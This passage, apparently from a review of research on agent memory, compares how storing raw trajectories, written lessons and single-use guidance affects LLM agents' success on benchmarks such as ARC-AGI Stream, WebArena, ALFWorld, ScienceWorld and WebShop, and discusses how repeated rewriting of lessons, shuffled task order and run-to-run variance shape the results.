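
The team proposes three causes, and the stores contain examples of each.

A model that generalises from several episodes has to recognise which of them belong together. When the model was free to take its time on ARC-AGI Stream, it took 71 updates and 568 examples for its stored episodes to cover all six families of puzzle. When it had to write lessons after every batch of eight, it often merged puzzles that had little in common. One lesson began as a sound rule about keeping the objects inside a frame. The model then added a step that fitted no family of puzzle in the set, in which the solver looks outside the frame for an object of the same shape and copies its colour into the centre of the one inside.

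Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson holds. A ScienceWorld memory store contained the advice that a lighter, a fire or an oven may be necessary in tasks about changing the state of a substance. Those tasks include freezing water, for which a heat source is no help.

The team measured how much one such lesson hurt performance on WebShop. A model had derived eight workflows from 128 perfect shopping trips. The eighth was an instruction to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but it didn't define "suitable". GPT-5.4-mini made 7 perfect purchases in 50 attempts with all eight workflows and 14 after the team deleted the eighth. Page turns fell from 421 to 181. These were single runs, but the explanation is convincing because the drop in page turns is large and page turning is what the deleted workflow prescribed.

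The third cause is overfitting, or learning the details of the examples rather than the rule behind them. When the team repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An ALFWorld memory store contained a similar lesson for tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. The lesson was to finish by taking the vase from the desk, which doesn't help when the object is a CD on a shelf.

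### Keeping the episodes

If the lessons drawn from good episodes are bad, an agent might do better by reading the episodes themselves. The team's control condition therefore skipped repeated consolidation and put a log of past trajectories in the prompt. On ALFWorld, averaged over four runs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6 percent of tasks without memory and 91.1 percent with the full log. It solved 75.3 percent with ACE, 69.0 percent with Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1 percent with Dynamic Cheatsheet. All three systems helped, but much less than the log from which they had drawn their lessons.

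The results on AppWorld were less one-sided. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE reached 74 percent, compared with 70 percent for the best version of the log and 68 percent without memory. Allard and colleagues' Gaia2 test had the opposite result, with written lessons beating whole trajectories.

The logs were not really raw, either. On AppWorld, a model had condensed each trajectory into a prose summary, and on ALFWorld, the summaries included a field for strategic guidelines, which are effectively lessons. The logs were different because a model wrote each entry once and never revised it.

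The team also let agents on ARC-AGI Stream choose how to manage their memory. Each agent had one space for episodes and another for lessons, and at each update it could keep an episode, delete one or consolidate. Agents mostly filled the space for episodes and wrote few lessons. The paper reports that they reached twice the accuracy of agents that had to consolidate at every update and could keep no episodes. Agents that could not write lessons did about as well as those with a choice, and agents that could read only their lessons did no better than agents with no memory.

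Letting agents choose when to consolidate looks less effective in the team's ten-run repeats. When puzzles arrived one at a time, agents that could choose finished at 49.0 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for agents that had to consolidate. With batches of 8 and 32, the agents that had to consolidate finished ahead by 8 and 4 points, respectively. The case for keeping episodes is therefore stronger than the case for letting agents decide when to consolidate.

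To find which step of the update procedure did harm, the team gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and varied the rules for what it could do to the memory store. The table shows accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
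| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the trajectories, with no lessons | 76.6 |

Forbidding edits helped, and allowing deletion as well helped more, so discarding entries doesn't cause the damage. Hiding the old lessons also helped, presumably because a flawed lesson influences the next one when the model can see it. But hiding them is impractical because the model can't avoid repeating itself, and with batches of eight the store became too large for the prompt. Even the best lesson-writing condition lost something, which suggests that a model drops useful detail when it first writes up an episode. The three middle figures have no error estimates, so their exact order is uncertain.

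### Rewriting, or experience as such

These results are much stronger evidence against repeated rewriting than against learning from experience. Accuracy on ARC-AGI Stream rose from 38.6 to 76.6 percent when the agent could read its past trajectories, and it did not decline as the stream went on. The consolidation schedule also matters. In the ten-run repeats, agents that consolidated 32 puzzles at a time scored 56.2 percent after 100 updates and 59.0 after 400. Even the worst procedure in the table finished a few points above the no-memory baseline. The paper's experiments provide good evidence that rewriting can erase a gain, but performance fell below the baseline only in some tests.

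The design of the stream also favours the team's conclusion in two ways. First, there are only 42 combinations of object and operation, and each stored trajectory contains working code, so an agent with a long log will often have something close to the answer in its prompt. Few real jobs are this repetitive. Second, the whole store goes into the prompt, so a bad lesson is present for every puzzle, whereas a system that retrieves a few entries per task might leave it out. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than 4 points, so length itself was not the problem.

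The design may understate the harm because it uses trajectories fixed in advance. In deployment, an agent's bad lessons also affect the episodes it learns from next.

Results on WebArena, a more realistic benchmark, provide independent support. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempts each task eight times, compares the attempts and writes a lesson from the differences. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2 percent of tasks without memory. It solved 72.9 percent when the system could add and delete lessons, 70.1 percent when it could only add them, and 54.6 percent when it could also edit and merge them repeatedly. Rewriting the lessons pushed a recent and capable model almost ten points below its baseline.

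The same paper shows that a memory store can become harmful even when its old entries are left alone, so some pruning seems necessary. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a long sequence of coding tasks with Agent Workflow Memory and with ReasoningBank, which adds new strategies without merging or pruning old ones. Both helped at first, but both eventually fell below the no-memory baseline, on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. By the 400th task, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, while the *Hippo* system, which was still well ahead of its baseline, held 83. The researchers suggest that new entries crowded out useful old ones and that the agent kept retrieving lessons that were wrong. An add-only version of their own system also finished 14 to 16 points behind the full one.

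Consolidation can also work well when a model does it sparingly. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 290 lessons from its own AppWorld episodes and then merge only those that gave the same advice. This left 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson. With all 191 in the prompt, success on the test tasks rose from 79.8 to 89.3 percent. An earlier consolidation prompt, written to produce a small set of highly relevant rules, yielded 12 that read well but raised success only to 82.7 percent.

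None of the five models tested with their full sets of guidelines scored below its baseline. This is good evidence against the broad claim that consolidated lessons do harm. But the models consolidated their lessons only once, before the test, so the result provides little evidence about what happens by the 400th update.

A single pass can also produce unsound lessons. One guideline, supported by many of the lessons, was to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the guideline by hand because their system counted how often a lesson recurred but could not detect that it was wrong.

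## Web tasks: whether the gains survive repeated runs and shuffled order

Much of the case for stored experience rests on the WebArena gains of Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. These gains appear to come from single runs in the benchmark's numbered task order. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues reran both methods to test whether the gains held up with a better agent, several runs and a different task order.

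Their agent used GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the lessons. They tested it on WebArena's 812 tasks, 910 tasks from VisualWebArena, where the agent has to understand images, and 267 from SCUBA, which covers administration, sales and support work in customer-management software. They ran each setting three times. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also shuffled the tasks into two random orders and ran each order three times. The table shows average success rates in percent.

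| Memory and task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, first shuffle | 49.1 | 52.4 | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory, second shuffle | 49.8 | 52.9 | – |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |
| ReasoningBank, first shuffle | 49.8 | 56.0 | – |
| ReasoningBank, second shuffle | 50.7 | 56.4 | – |

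In the default order, neither method made much difference. ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena amounts to about 12 tasks out of 812, and a t-test gives p = 0.23, so a difference at least this large would appear almost a quarter of the time if memory had no effect. After three more runs of each condition, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, which is weak evidence of a small gain.

The effects on individual sites were larger than the average effect. Over six runs, ReasoningBank raised success from 45.8 to 51.1 percent on the shopping site and from 53.7 to 58.3 percent on GitLab, the code-hosting site. On tasks that span several sites, success fell from 34.0 to 28.1 percent. Some of the site-level differences, both increases and decreases, were statistically significant, so the lessons were probably changing the agent's behaviour even though the overall success rate barely changed.

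### How much one run differs from the next

On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best of the agent's three runs without memory solved 8 more tasks than the worst, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 14 tasks. Comparing one run with memory to one without could therefore show a 4.4-point gain even if memory had no effect.

The agent without memory solved 43.3 percent of WebArena tasks in all three runs and 65.4 percent in at least one, so more than a fifth of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. This noise can build up when the agent has a memory store. If it happens to fail an early task, it writes a different lesson than it would have after a success, and it then starts later tasks with a different store.

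Ye and colleagues measured the spread between runs for ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on 12 groups of tasks. Compared with no memory, the spread rose in 17 of the 24 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and about half the cases would rise by chance if memory had no effect. The evidence for an increase is stronger for ReasoningBank, where the spread rose in 10 of 12 cases, than for Agent Workflow Memory, where it rose in seven.

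ReasoningBank's tendency to increase the spread between runs is weaker with other models. Across the default order and one shuffle of WebArena, it increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce. But the runs still differed a lot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and ReasoningBank, the best and worst GitLab runs were 9.4 points apart.

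Researchers can average results over several runs, but someone who deploys an agent gets only one run, with whatever lessons the agent happened to learn in the first week. Cost is a weak reason to test only once, at least with small models, since a full pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost about $25.

### Shuffling the tasks

On WebArena, shuffling the task order clearly hurt the agent when it used memory. In the first shuffle, it solved about 46 fewer tasks with Agent Workflow Memory than with no memory, and about 41 fewer with ReasoningBank. These gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs, and the second shuffle produced similar gaps.

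Ye and colleagues point out that the default task order is a hidden curriculum, with easier tasks first. In two of their three plots, the no-memory agent's success rate over a moving window of 30 tasks started around 75 percent and dropped below 40 percent after task 150. The benchmark's creators probably wrote simple tasks first and more ambitious ones later. An agent that follows this order therefore collects lessons from its successes on the easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones.

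When tasks are shuffled, some of the first ones are too hard for the agent. ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons from each failure, but the model usually knows only that the attempt failed, so it has to guess why. A wrong guess does the most harm early on, when the store contains little else to retrieve. It also remains in the store, because ReasoningBank never deletes anything.

This explanation fits Agent Workflow Memory less well. That method writes workflows only from successful episodes, and Ye and colleagues gave it the true outcomes, so an early failure should leave it with fewer workflows rather than bad ones. Yet its score fell slightly more than ReasoningBank's.

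The two methods also led to similar scores. On the shop's administration pages, the agent scored 62.6 percent without memory and between 54.8 and 56.8 percent with either method in either shuffle. On GitLab, it scored 53.9 percent without memory and between 44.6 and 46.7 percent with it. The two memory stores are so different that it would be a little surprising if they lowered scores by such similar amounts.

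Another possible cause is changes left on the websites by earlier tasks. Some WebArena tasks edit a site's content, and if the harness doesn't restore the site after each task, a shuffled order could put an edit before a task that relies on the original page. This would also hurt an agent without memory. Ye and colleagues report their baseline in only one order, so their results can't rule this out. Three shuffled runs without memory would cost about $75 and would largely settle whether this is the cause.

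With tasks shuffled on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.1 and 1.5 points above the baseline, slightly better than in the default order. Agent Workflow Memory scored 2.0 to 2.5 points below the baseline.

Shuffling can also separate similar tasks, which seems to affect scores by itself. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that scored 44.1 percent with GPT-4o-mini when tasks from the same scenario were grouped together and 39.6 percent when they were in random order. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the figures were 48.0 and 44.3 percent. The researchers then kept the random order but grouped new trajectories of the same kind into batches of up to five before adding them to memory. This recovered 45 percent of the loss with the first model and 65 percent with the second.

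Order matters most when similar-looking tasks need opposite behaviour. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tool-use tasks with Gemini 3.6 Flash and ReasoningBank. In the first 50 tasks, the user left out some details and the agent had to ask for them. Its success rate on held-out tasks of this kind rose by 12.5 points. In the next 50, the user supplied everything and the checker penalised needless questions. Afterwards, the gain on the first kind had shrunk to 4.5 points. The harness retrieves the lesson from the most similar past request, and the two kinds of request look much alike.

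### Plausible lessons that don't apply

Ye and colleagues read part of ReasoningBank's store to see what had gone wrong. Many lessons were sensible in general but unsuited to this agent. Advice to use an API, an interface through which programs request data directly, appeared repeatedly, but this agent could only operate a browser. The model that wrote the lessons had no information about this limit. Other lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation. The test had no user to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until it ran out of time.

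Some bad lessons came from unclear tasks. In one task on the shopping site, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked to see something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it gave medical advice and failed the task. It then wrote itself a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving such advice.

A checker error also misled the agent. The checker rejected a correct answer of "$0.00" because the expected answer was "0", and the agent concluded that next time it should check whether the user had shopped under a different account.

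An agent can also learn an unsound method from a task it completed correctly. When the map site failed to show a route, the agent took the coordinates of an airport and a university from the page's URL. It calculated the straight-line distance with the Haversine formula, multiplied by about 1.3 to allow for roads, and concluded that the drive would take less than an hour. The answer was right, so the agent saved the method as a fallback. The earlier the agent stored this method, the more often it retrieved it later. Knowing the true outcome does not prevent this error, because the unsound method produced a correct answer.

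ReasoningBank may contribute to the problem by instructing the model to write generalisable insights and not to mention specific websites. This should help lessons transfer, but it makes the model less likely to record how a particular site works, which could be the most useful information on a benchmark with only a few sites.

To reduce the loss from shuffling, Ye and colleagues showed the lesson-writing model the grading criteria with the result for each, and the error messages from failed clicks and text entries. They also revised its prompt to rule out APIs and requests for confirmation, and to ask for knowledge of how to navigate the site. Together, these changes raised success from 49.8 to 52.7 percent in the first shuffle and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculated that this recovered 31 percent of the loss. Success with ReasoningBank was still 2 to 3 points lower than with no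 memory.

Even that partial repair may overstate what a deployed agent would gain, because it relied partly on the grading criteria. These can contain the correct answer, such as the name of a best-selling product that the agent missed, and a deployed agent would rarely have anything like them. The other two changes, error messages and a better prompt, would be easy to provide. In the first shuffle, each of the three changes helped modestly on its own.

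### Stronger baselines

Ye and colleagues' supplementary tests partly address the possible objection that GPT-5-mini is a small model and may write poor lessons. On WebArena, GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6 percent without memory, 40.5 percent with ReasoningBank in the default order and 37.0 percent with ReasoningBank in the first shuffled order. In the same three conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0, 51.0 and 48.0 percent.

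The Gemini result can be compared with that of Ouyang and colleagues, who used the same model when they introduced ReasoningBank. Both teams ran the same 655 tasks on the shopping, administration, GitLab and forum sites. Calculated from each team's figures, the score on these tasks rose from 48.4 to 55.7 percent with memory in Ouyang and colleagues' test, and from 52.7 to 54.9 in Ye and colleagues'. The scores with memory are close, so the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.2 mostly because the baseline was higher. The baselines differ most on GitLab, where the agent without memory scored 35.0 percent in the original test and 48.7 in the new one. A better harness seems to have provided much of the improvement that originally came from the lessons.

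Agent Workflow Memory shows the same pattern over a longer period. It raised the success rate on WebArena by 12 points from a baseline of 23.5 percent, then by 3.6 points from 32.7 percent, and then lowered it by 0.7 points from 54.8 percent. The models and harnesses differ, so this is only a rough trend, but it is a reason to be cautious about new methods that report improvements at low success rates. The best overall success rate on WebArena in *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) is 38.7 percent, 16 points below what Ye and colleagues' agent achieved without memory.

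A lack of room for improvement is a less convincing explanation, because the human success rate on WebArena is still 23 points above Ye and colleagues' baseline. GPT-OSS-120B had even more room and gained nothing. However, some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous requests and checker errors, which lessons about websites are unlikely to fix, so agents have less room to improve than the gap to human performance suggests.

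A stronger objection is that two methods can't represent the whole field. On SCUBA, Ye and colleagues also tried Synapse, an older method that shows the agent whole past trajectories as examples. It raised success from 29.7 to 33.2 percent, more than twice ReasoningBank's gain, which fits the evidence that keeping episodes can work better than writing lessons. But they did not shuffle the order of SCUBA's tasks, and the advantage may not be general. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, and found that written workflows and strategies could beat retrieved trajectories on web tasks.

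In their last test, Ye and colleagues tried a more flexible store, a folder of notes and skills that a second agent edited after reviewing each episode, but it did no better. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing calendars and email, success fell from 24.5 to 22.3 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5 to 29.7 percent with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Other repeated tests

An independent team, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion on WebArena in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* They tested Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and the method that stores skills as Python functions on the same four sites with three recent models, with three runs of each. Because reading and writing memories uses tokens, in their main comparison they allowed the agent without memory 15 steps per task instead of 10. It usually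 still used no more tokens than the memory methods. With Gemini 3 Flash, this agent solved 44.8 percent of tasks, while the three memory methods solved between 39.3 and 41.0 percent. It also solved the most tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B.

The extra steps make this a test of value for money rather than of memory gain. But Hajimiri and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash without memory and with a 10-step limit, and it averaged 41.4 percent. That is 2.1 points above Agent Workflow Memory and 0.4 above the Python skills, which ran in the same harness. ReasoningBank scored 39.3 percent, but it ran in its own harness, so that comparison is less controlled. The 10-step limit should, if anything, have favoured memory, since one of its main advertised benefits is that agents finish sooner.

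These methods relied on a model to judge success, as they would in deployment, and the judges did badly. On the shopping site, more than half of the episodes that ReasoningBank's judge marked as successes were failures. Ouyang and colleagues' method had still worked with a noisy simulated judge, but the simulation flipped verdicts at random. Real judges may make the same mistake on every task of a certain kind, which would be more damaging.

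Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show a benefit from memory on WebArena because its tasks are mostly self-contained. On a set of routine office tasks in the business platform ServiceNow, ReasoningBank and the 15-step agent both scored 55.6 percent. The researchers expect memory to do better where tasks are more alike or where later tasks depend on information from earlier ones.

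The best recent evidence that agents can still learn when task order is shuffled comes from web research. Yan and colleagues included BrowseComp-Plus in their tests, in which the agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of web documents. They shuffled the tasks three ways and tried five methods with each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34 percent without memory and between 43 and 50 percent, depending on the method, with a memory store used only for this benchmark. With ReasoningBank in a stream that mixed six benchmarks, it reached 52.7 percent.

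The size of that gain is uncertain because the baseline appears to be a single run over 50 questions, and an unlucky run could easily score several points too low. The other two models started higher and changed much less. With a separate store, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70 percent without memory and 69 to 73 percent with it, while GPT-5.4 started at 50 percent and did worse with four of the five methods.

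## Embodied tasks: how far memory lifts agents over repeated rounds

A memory store should help agents more with household chores than with web tasks. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so an agent that learns to heat an egg will soon have to heat a potato, and it can reuse most of what it learned. If stored experience can keep improving an agent over many rounds, we should see it in ALFWorld.

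Researchers call these tasks embodied because the agent acts on objects around it. Most of the evidence comes from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, text-only simulations in which the agent types a command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" and reads a sentence in reply. The results therefore measure searching and planning, and provide little evidence about physical skill.

### Early learning curves

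The best-known early system, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023), played Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools. GPT-4 proposed its own tasks and wrote a program for each, and the system saved a program as a skill once another GPT-4 agent judged that it had worked. The agent kept finding new items, reaching 63 different ones after 160 rounds of prompting. Without the stored skills, its progress tended to plateau in the later stages.

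That curve can't show harm, because the number of items found never falls and the agent could return to tasks it had failed. In a better test, the agent started in a new world with no items and attempted four unseen tasks three times each. It needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with its skills and 26 to 36 without them, so the skills clearly saved effort. They did less to expand what it could do, since it succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts without them.

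*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) measured learning on held-out tasks. The memory store kept only successful trajectories, and the harness gave GPT-4o-mini the six most similar ones at each step. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 73 percent of the time with 18 human-written examples, 84 percent after 100 training tasks and 89 percent after 3,500. About two-thirds of the gain came from the first 3 percent of the training tasks. The curves also flattened on database queries, where success rose from 75 to 79 percent, and in a game of combining elements, where it rose from 55 to 64 percent.

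Sarukkai and colleagues say the curves flatten because each new example is retrieved less often as the store grows. The curves were also bumpy. Some successful trajectories made the agent worse when it used them as examples, and five stores built from the same tasks differed noticeably in quality. Choosing the best stores and the most useful examples raised success on ALFWorld to 93 percent.

Retries alone can produce a similar improvement. The agent with the original 18 examples solved 92 percent of the ALFWorld tasks at least once in three tries. Retries may also explain some of Reflexion's gain on the same benchmark, where its curve jumped after the first attempt and then climbed steadily for 11 more rounds. Shinn and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent had completed it in any round so far, so the curve could never fall.

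### Ten rounds of practice

*More Memory, Worse Agents* is the most direct test of repeated practice on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran three open-weight models through ten rounds of 50 training tasks on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. After each round, they tested the models on 134 held-out tasks in ALFWorld, 60 in ScienceWorld and 100 in WebShop.

They compared four kinds of memory store. The first held trajectories, the second lessons, and the third both. The fourth held trajectories that a model could use to write guidance for each new task, and the harness deleted the guidance afterwards. They also tested Reflexion, ExpeL and AutoRefine, which regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons. The no-memory baseline was ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

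The table shows success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs. The last column also includes the three WebShop results.

| Memory | ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 9.4 | 27.2 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
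| Reflexion | 46.7 | 87.3 | 98.0 | 22.8 | 33.9 | 44.5 | 52.9 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 5.0 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| AutoRefine | 36.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 15.3 | 27.8 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Trajectories | 41.6 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 20.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 42.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 18.9 | 34.0 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 33.3 | 81.9 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 36.3 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| Guidance used once | 54.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 30.6 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 59.9 |

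Some gains are very large. With single-use guidance, Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 70.4 to 96.0 percent on ALFWorld and nearly doubled its score on ScienceWorld. Even the plain store of trajectories added 14 points on ALFWorld and almost 17 on ScienceWorld.

In one severe case, ExpeL cut Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 percent, although it raised Qwen's by 18 points and Gemma's by 24. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. Part of the reason may be that ExpeL puts its whole list of insights into every prompt, so a weak model that writes bad insights cannot avoid them.

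Harm of this kind was rare. Across seven memory methods and nine combinations of model and benchmark, memory did worse than the baseline in only five of 63 comparisons. Three of the five involved Llama, the weakest model, and two of the five gaps were small enough to be noise. The paper's title better describes the effect of adding lessons to a store of trajectories, which lowered success in seven of the nine settings, though agents with both nearly always did better than those with no memory.

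The protocol freezes every method's memory during testing, which should prevent Reflexion's agents from reflecting on a failed held-out task and trying again. They retried tasks this way in the original experiment, but doing so here would make the comparison unfair. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted Reflexion to new tasks, so its scores are a little harder to interpret than the others.

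### The shape of the ten-round curves

The curves differed by model and benchmark, and Wang and colleagues do not identify a common round at which the curves levelled off. Single-use guidance finished highest in all six settings with Llama and Qwen, though it did not lead in every round. The lessons-only store fluctuated more with Qwen on WebShop than on ALFWorld. Llama with the combined store showed the clearest decline in the later rounds, particularly on ScienceWorld.

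With the combined store, the agent may have been giving up early. After the last round it averaged 1.15 calls to the model per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.25 when it had only trajectories. But stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with only lessons averaged almost as few calls, 1.33, and still succeeded on 18.9 percent of tasks, compared with 7.2 percent for the combined store.

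The 500 episodes provide limited evidence about the effects of long practice. The training sets contained only 150 to 200 tasks, so each agent attempted each task about three times on average. If each round's sample was independent of the others, the agent had seen about 80 percent of the ALFWorld training tasks by the end of round five. The curve may flatten after that because the agent gets too little new experience, even if it could still learn from more.

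*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a memory system for laboratory agents that deletes old entries as it runs. On a continuous stream of 500 ALFWorld episodes, an agent using this system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, 15.2 points more than ReAct. The memory store grew more slowly after the early phase and held 281 entries at the end. Memory clearly helped overall, but the score is an average over the whole stream, so it could hide a late decline.

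### Guidance that the agent uses once

Wang and colleagues call their best-performing design anti-persistence. The store keeps trajectories, their outcomes and a log of how the agent used past experience on each task. For a new task, the agent can read similar trajectories as they are, or a model can first turn them into actions to imitate, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. To choose among these four options, the harness looks up the ten most similar tasks in the log and computes a score for each option:

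score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln n / m)

Here n is the number of tasks retrieved from the log and m is the number of those where the agent used the option. The average reward gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and subtracts 0.05 whenever the model had to write guidance. The second term favours options with few trials so that the harness doesn't settle on one too soon.

The paper illustrates the process with an invented task of heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. In similar past episodes, one agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, and another put a potato on the table before heating it. The harness chooses the list of mistakes, so the model writes rules against both. The agent then completes the task, and the harness stores the new trajectory and discards the rules.

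The paper's most useful experiment changes only that last step. In both conditions a model wrote guidance for the current task, and the harness then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested. With Llama on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7 percent with discarded guidance and 26.7 percent with stored guidance, which was slightly below the no-memory baseline. The difference was 12.3 points for Llama on WebShop, 3.3 for Qwen on ALFWorld, and 6.7 for Qwen on WebShop. The same kind of guidance can evidently help on the task it was written for and hurt when the agent reads it again on other tasks.

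Screening lessons before storing them only partly helped. On WebShop, Qwen's score with a lessons-only store rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent when GPT-5.5 screened each lesson first. But adding the screened lessons to the single-use design lowered the score from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Wang and colleagues don't estimate the variation between runs for this test.

It is less certain that single-use guidance beats reading old trajectories. It scored 6.4 points higher on average, but the harness has several adjustable settings, and the defaults scored best on both benchmarks in every sensitivity test with Qwen. Raising the discount factor for older results only slightly, from 0.998 to 1, lowered success on ALFWorld from 96.0 to 88.7 percent. This pattern would be a little surprising if the researchers had fixed the defaults before seeing any held-out results.

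With other discount factors and retrieval limits, Qwen scored between 86 and 92 percent on ALFWorld, above the 84.4 percent it reached with stored trajectories alone. On WebShop it scored between 44.7 and 50.0, below the 50.7 it reached with stored trajectories alone. The advantage on ALFWorld therefore looks real but is probably smaller than the main reported figure, and the advantage on WebShop may depend on choosing these settings well.

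### How a deleted error can return

Wang and colleagues argue that a bad lesson can outlast its own deletion, through a process they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent has wrongly concluded that it should search the cabinets before using the microwave:

1. The harness retrieves this lesson for a new heating task.
2. The agent searches every cabinet, then heats the food and succeeds.
3. The harness stores the trajectory, including the pointless search.
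4. A maintenance routine notices that the lesson wastes time and deletes it.
5. A model later reads the stored trajectory, sees a success that began with a search of the cabinets, and writes a new lesson recommending one.

Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the trajectories it influenced, or any lessons already drawn from them. To remove the error completely, the harness would have to find and remove those as well.

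The paper breaks the risk at each writing step into three probabilities. Let q be the probability that the model is reading at least one trajectory produced under a bad lesson, α the probability that it then writes another bad lesson, and η the probability that the harness stores the result. The probability of all three is

q × α × η

A harness can therefore lower the risk by excluding suspect trajectories, writing lessons more carefully or rejecting bad ones. Single-use guidance makes η zero, but bad temporary advice can still shape a trajectory that the agent reads later. The formula covers only one step, so we can't use it to determine whether errors accumulate over many rounds.

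Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction in practice by tracing each new lesson to its "parents", the stored lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectory it came from. They flagged a lesson as bad if held-out episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than episodes that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

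Task difficulty could produce this association without any inherited error. If heating tasks are unusually hard, the harness will retrieve heating lessons mostly on tasks the agent fails. Those lessons will be flagged even if they are sound, and so will later lessons drawn from the same tasks. The researchers did not control for difficulty, and they do not report how many lessons were in each group or how many they could classify. They also caution that they did not check these totals against the underlying logs.

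The experiment on keeping or discarding guidance is stronger evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but it can't distinguish error reproduction from the simpler problem of an agent reading the same bad lesson twice. Researchers could test this more directly by planting a known error in the store, letting the agent act on it, and then deleting the error. In one condition, they would also delete the trajectories it had influenced. If the error came back mainly when those trajectories remained, that would be good evidence of reproduction.

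Wang and colleagues did plant errors in a smaller test, though only to measure their immediate effect. Qwen succeeded on 23 percent of 30 AppWorld tasks without skills, 40 percent with correct skills and 20 percent with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills it completed only about one task fewer than with none, so a bad lesson doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, and an error that the agent ignores is less likely to be passed on.

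### A benchmark with little room left

ALFWorld is no longer a good test of how far strong agents can improve. With Gemma, five of the seven memory methods scored between 95.3 and 98.0 percent. A one-point difference is little more than one task, so these scores are too close to rank the methods.

The newest models start with little room to improve. In *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 96.3 percent of the held-out tasks without memory and 99.3 percent with it. Judging by the results for each type of chore, the model solved five more tasks with memory but failed one it had solved without it, a net gain of four out of 134.

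High scores on ALFWorld are also weak evidence that an agent can handle new kinds of tasks, because the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Ferraz and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters on a scripted expert's recorded successes, and it scored 94.1 percent, above the expert's 89.6.

ScienceWorld leaves more room for improvement. In the same tests by Ye, Xu and colleagues, memory raised Qwen3.8-Max's average score from 48.4 to 67.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 25.0 to 56.2. Raw trajectories alone produced most of the gain, bringing the scores to 63.7 and 54.8. Adding general principles lowered both scores slightly, but having a model rewrite the principles for each task raised them above the level reached with trajectories alone. Both this result and the evidence for single-use guidance suggest that general advice works best when a model adapts it to the task.

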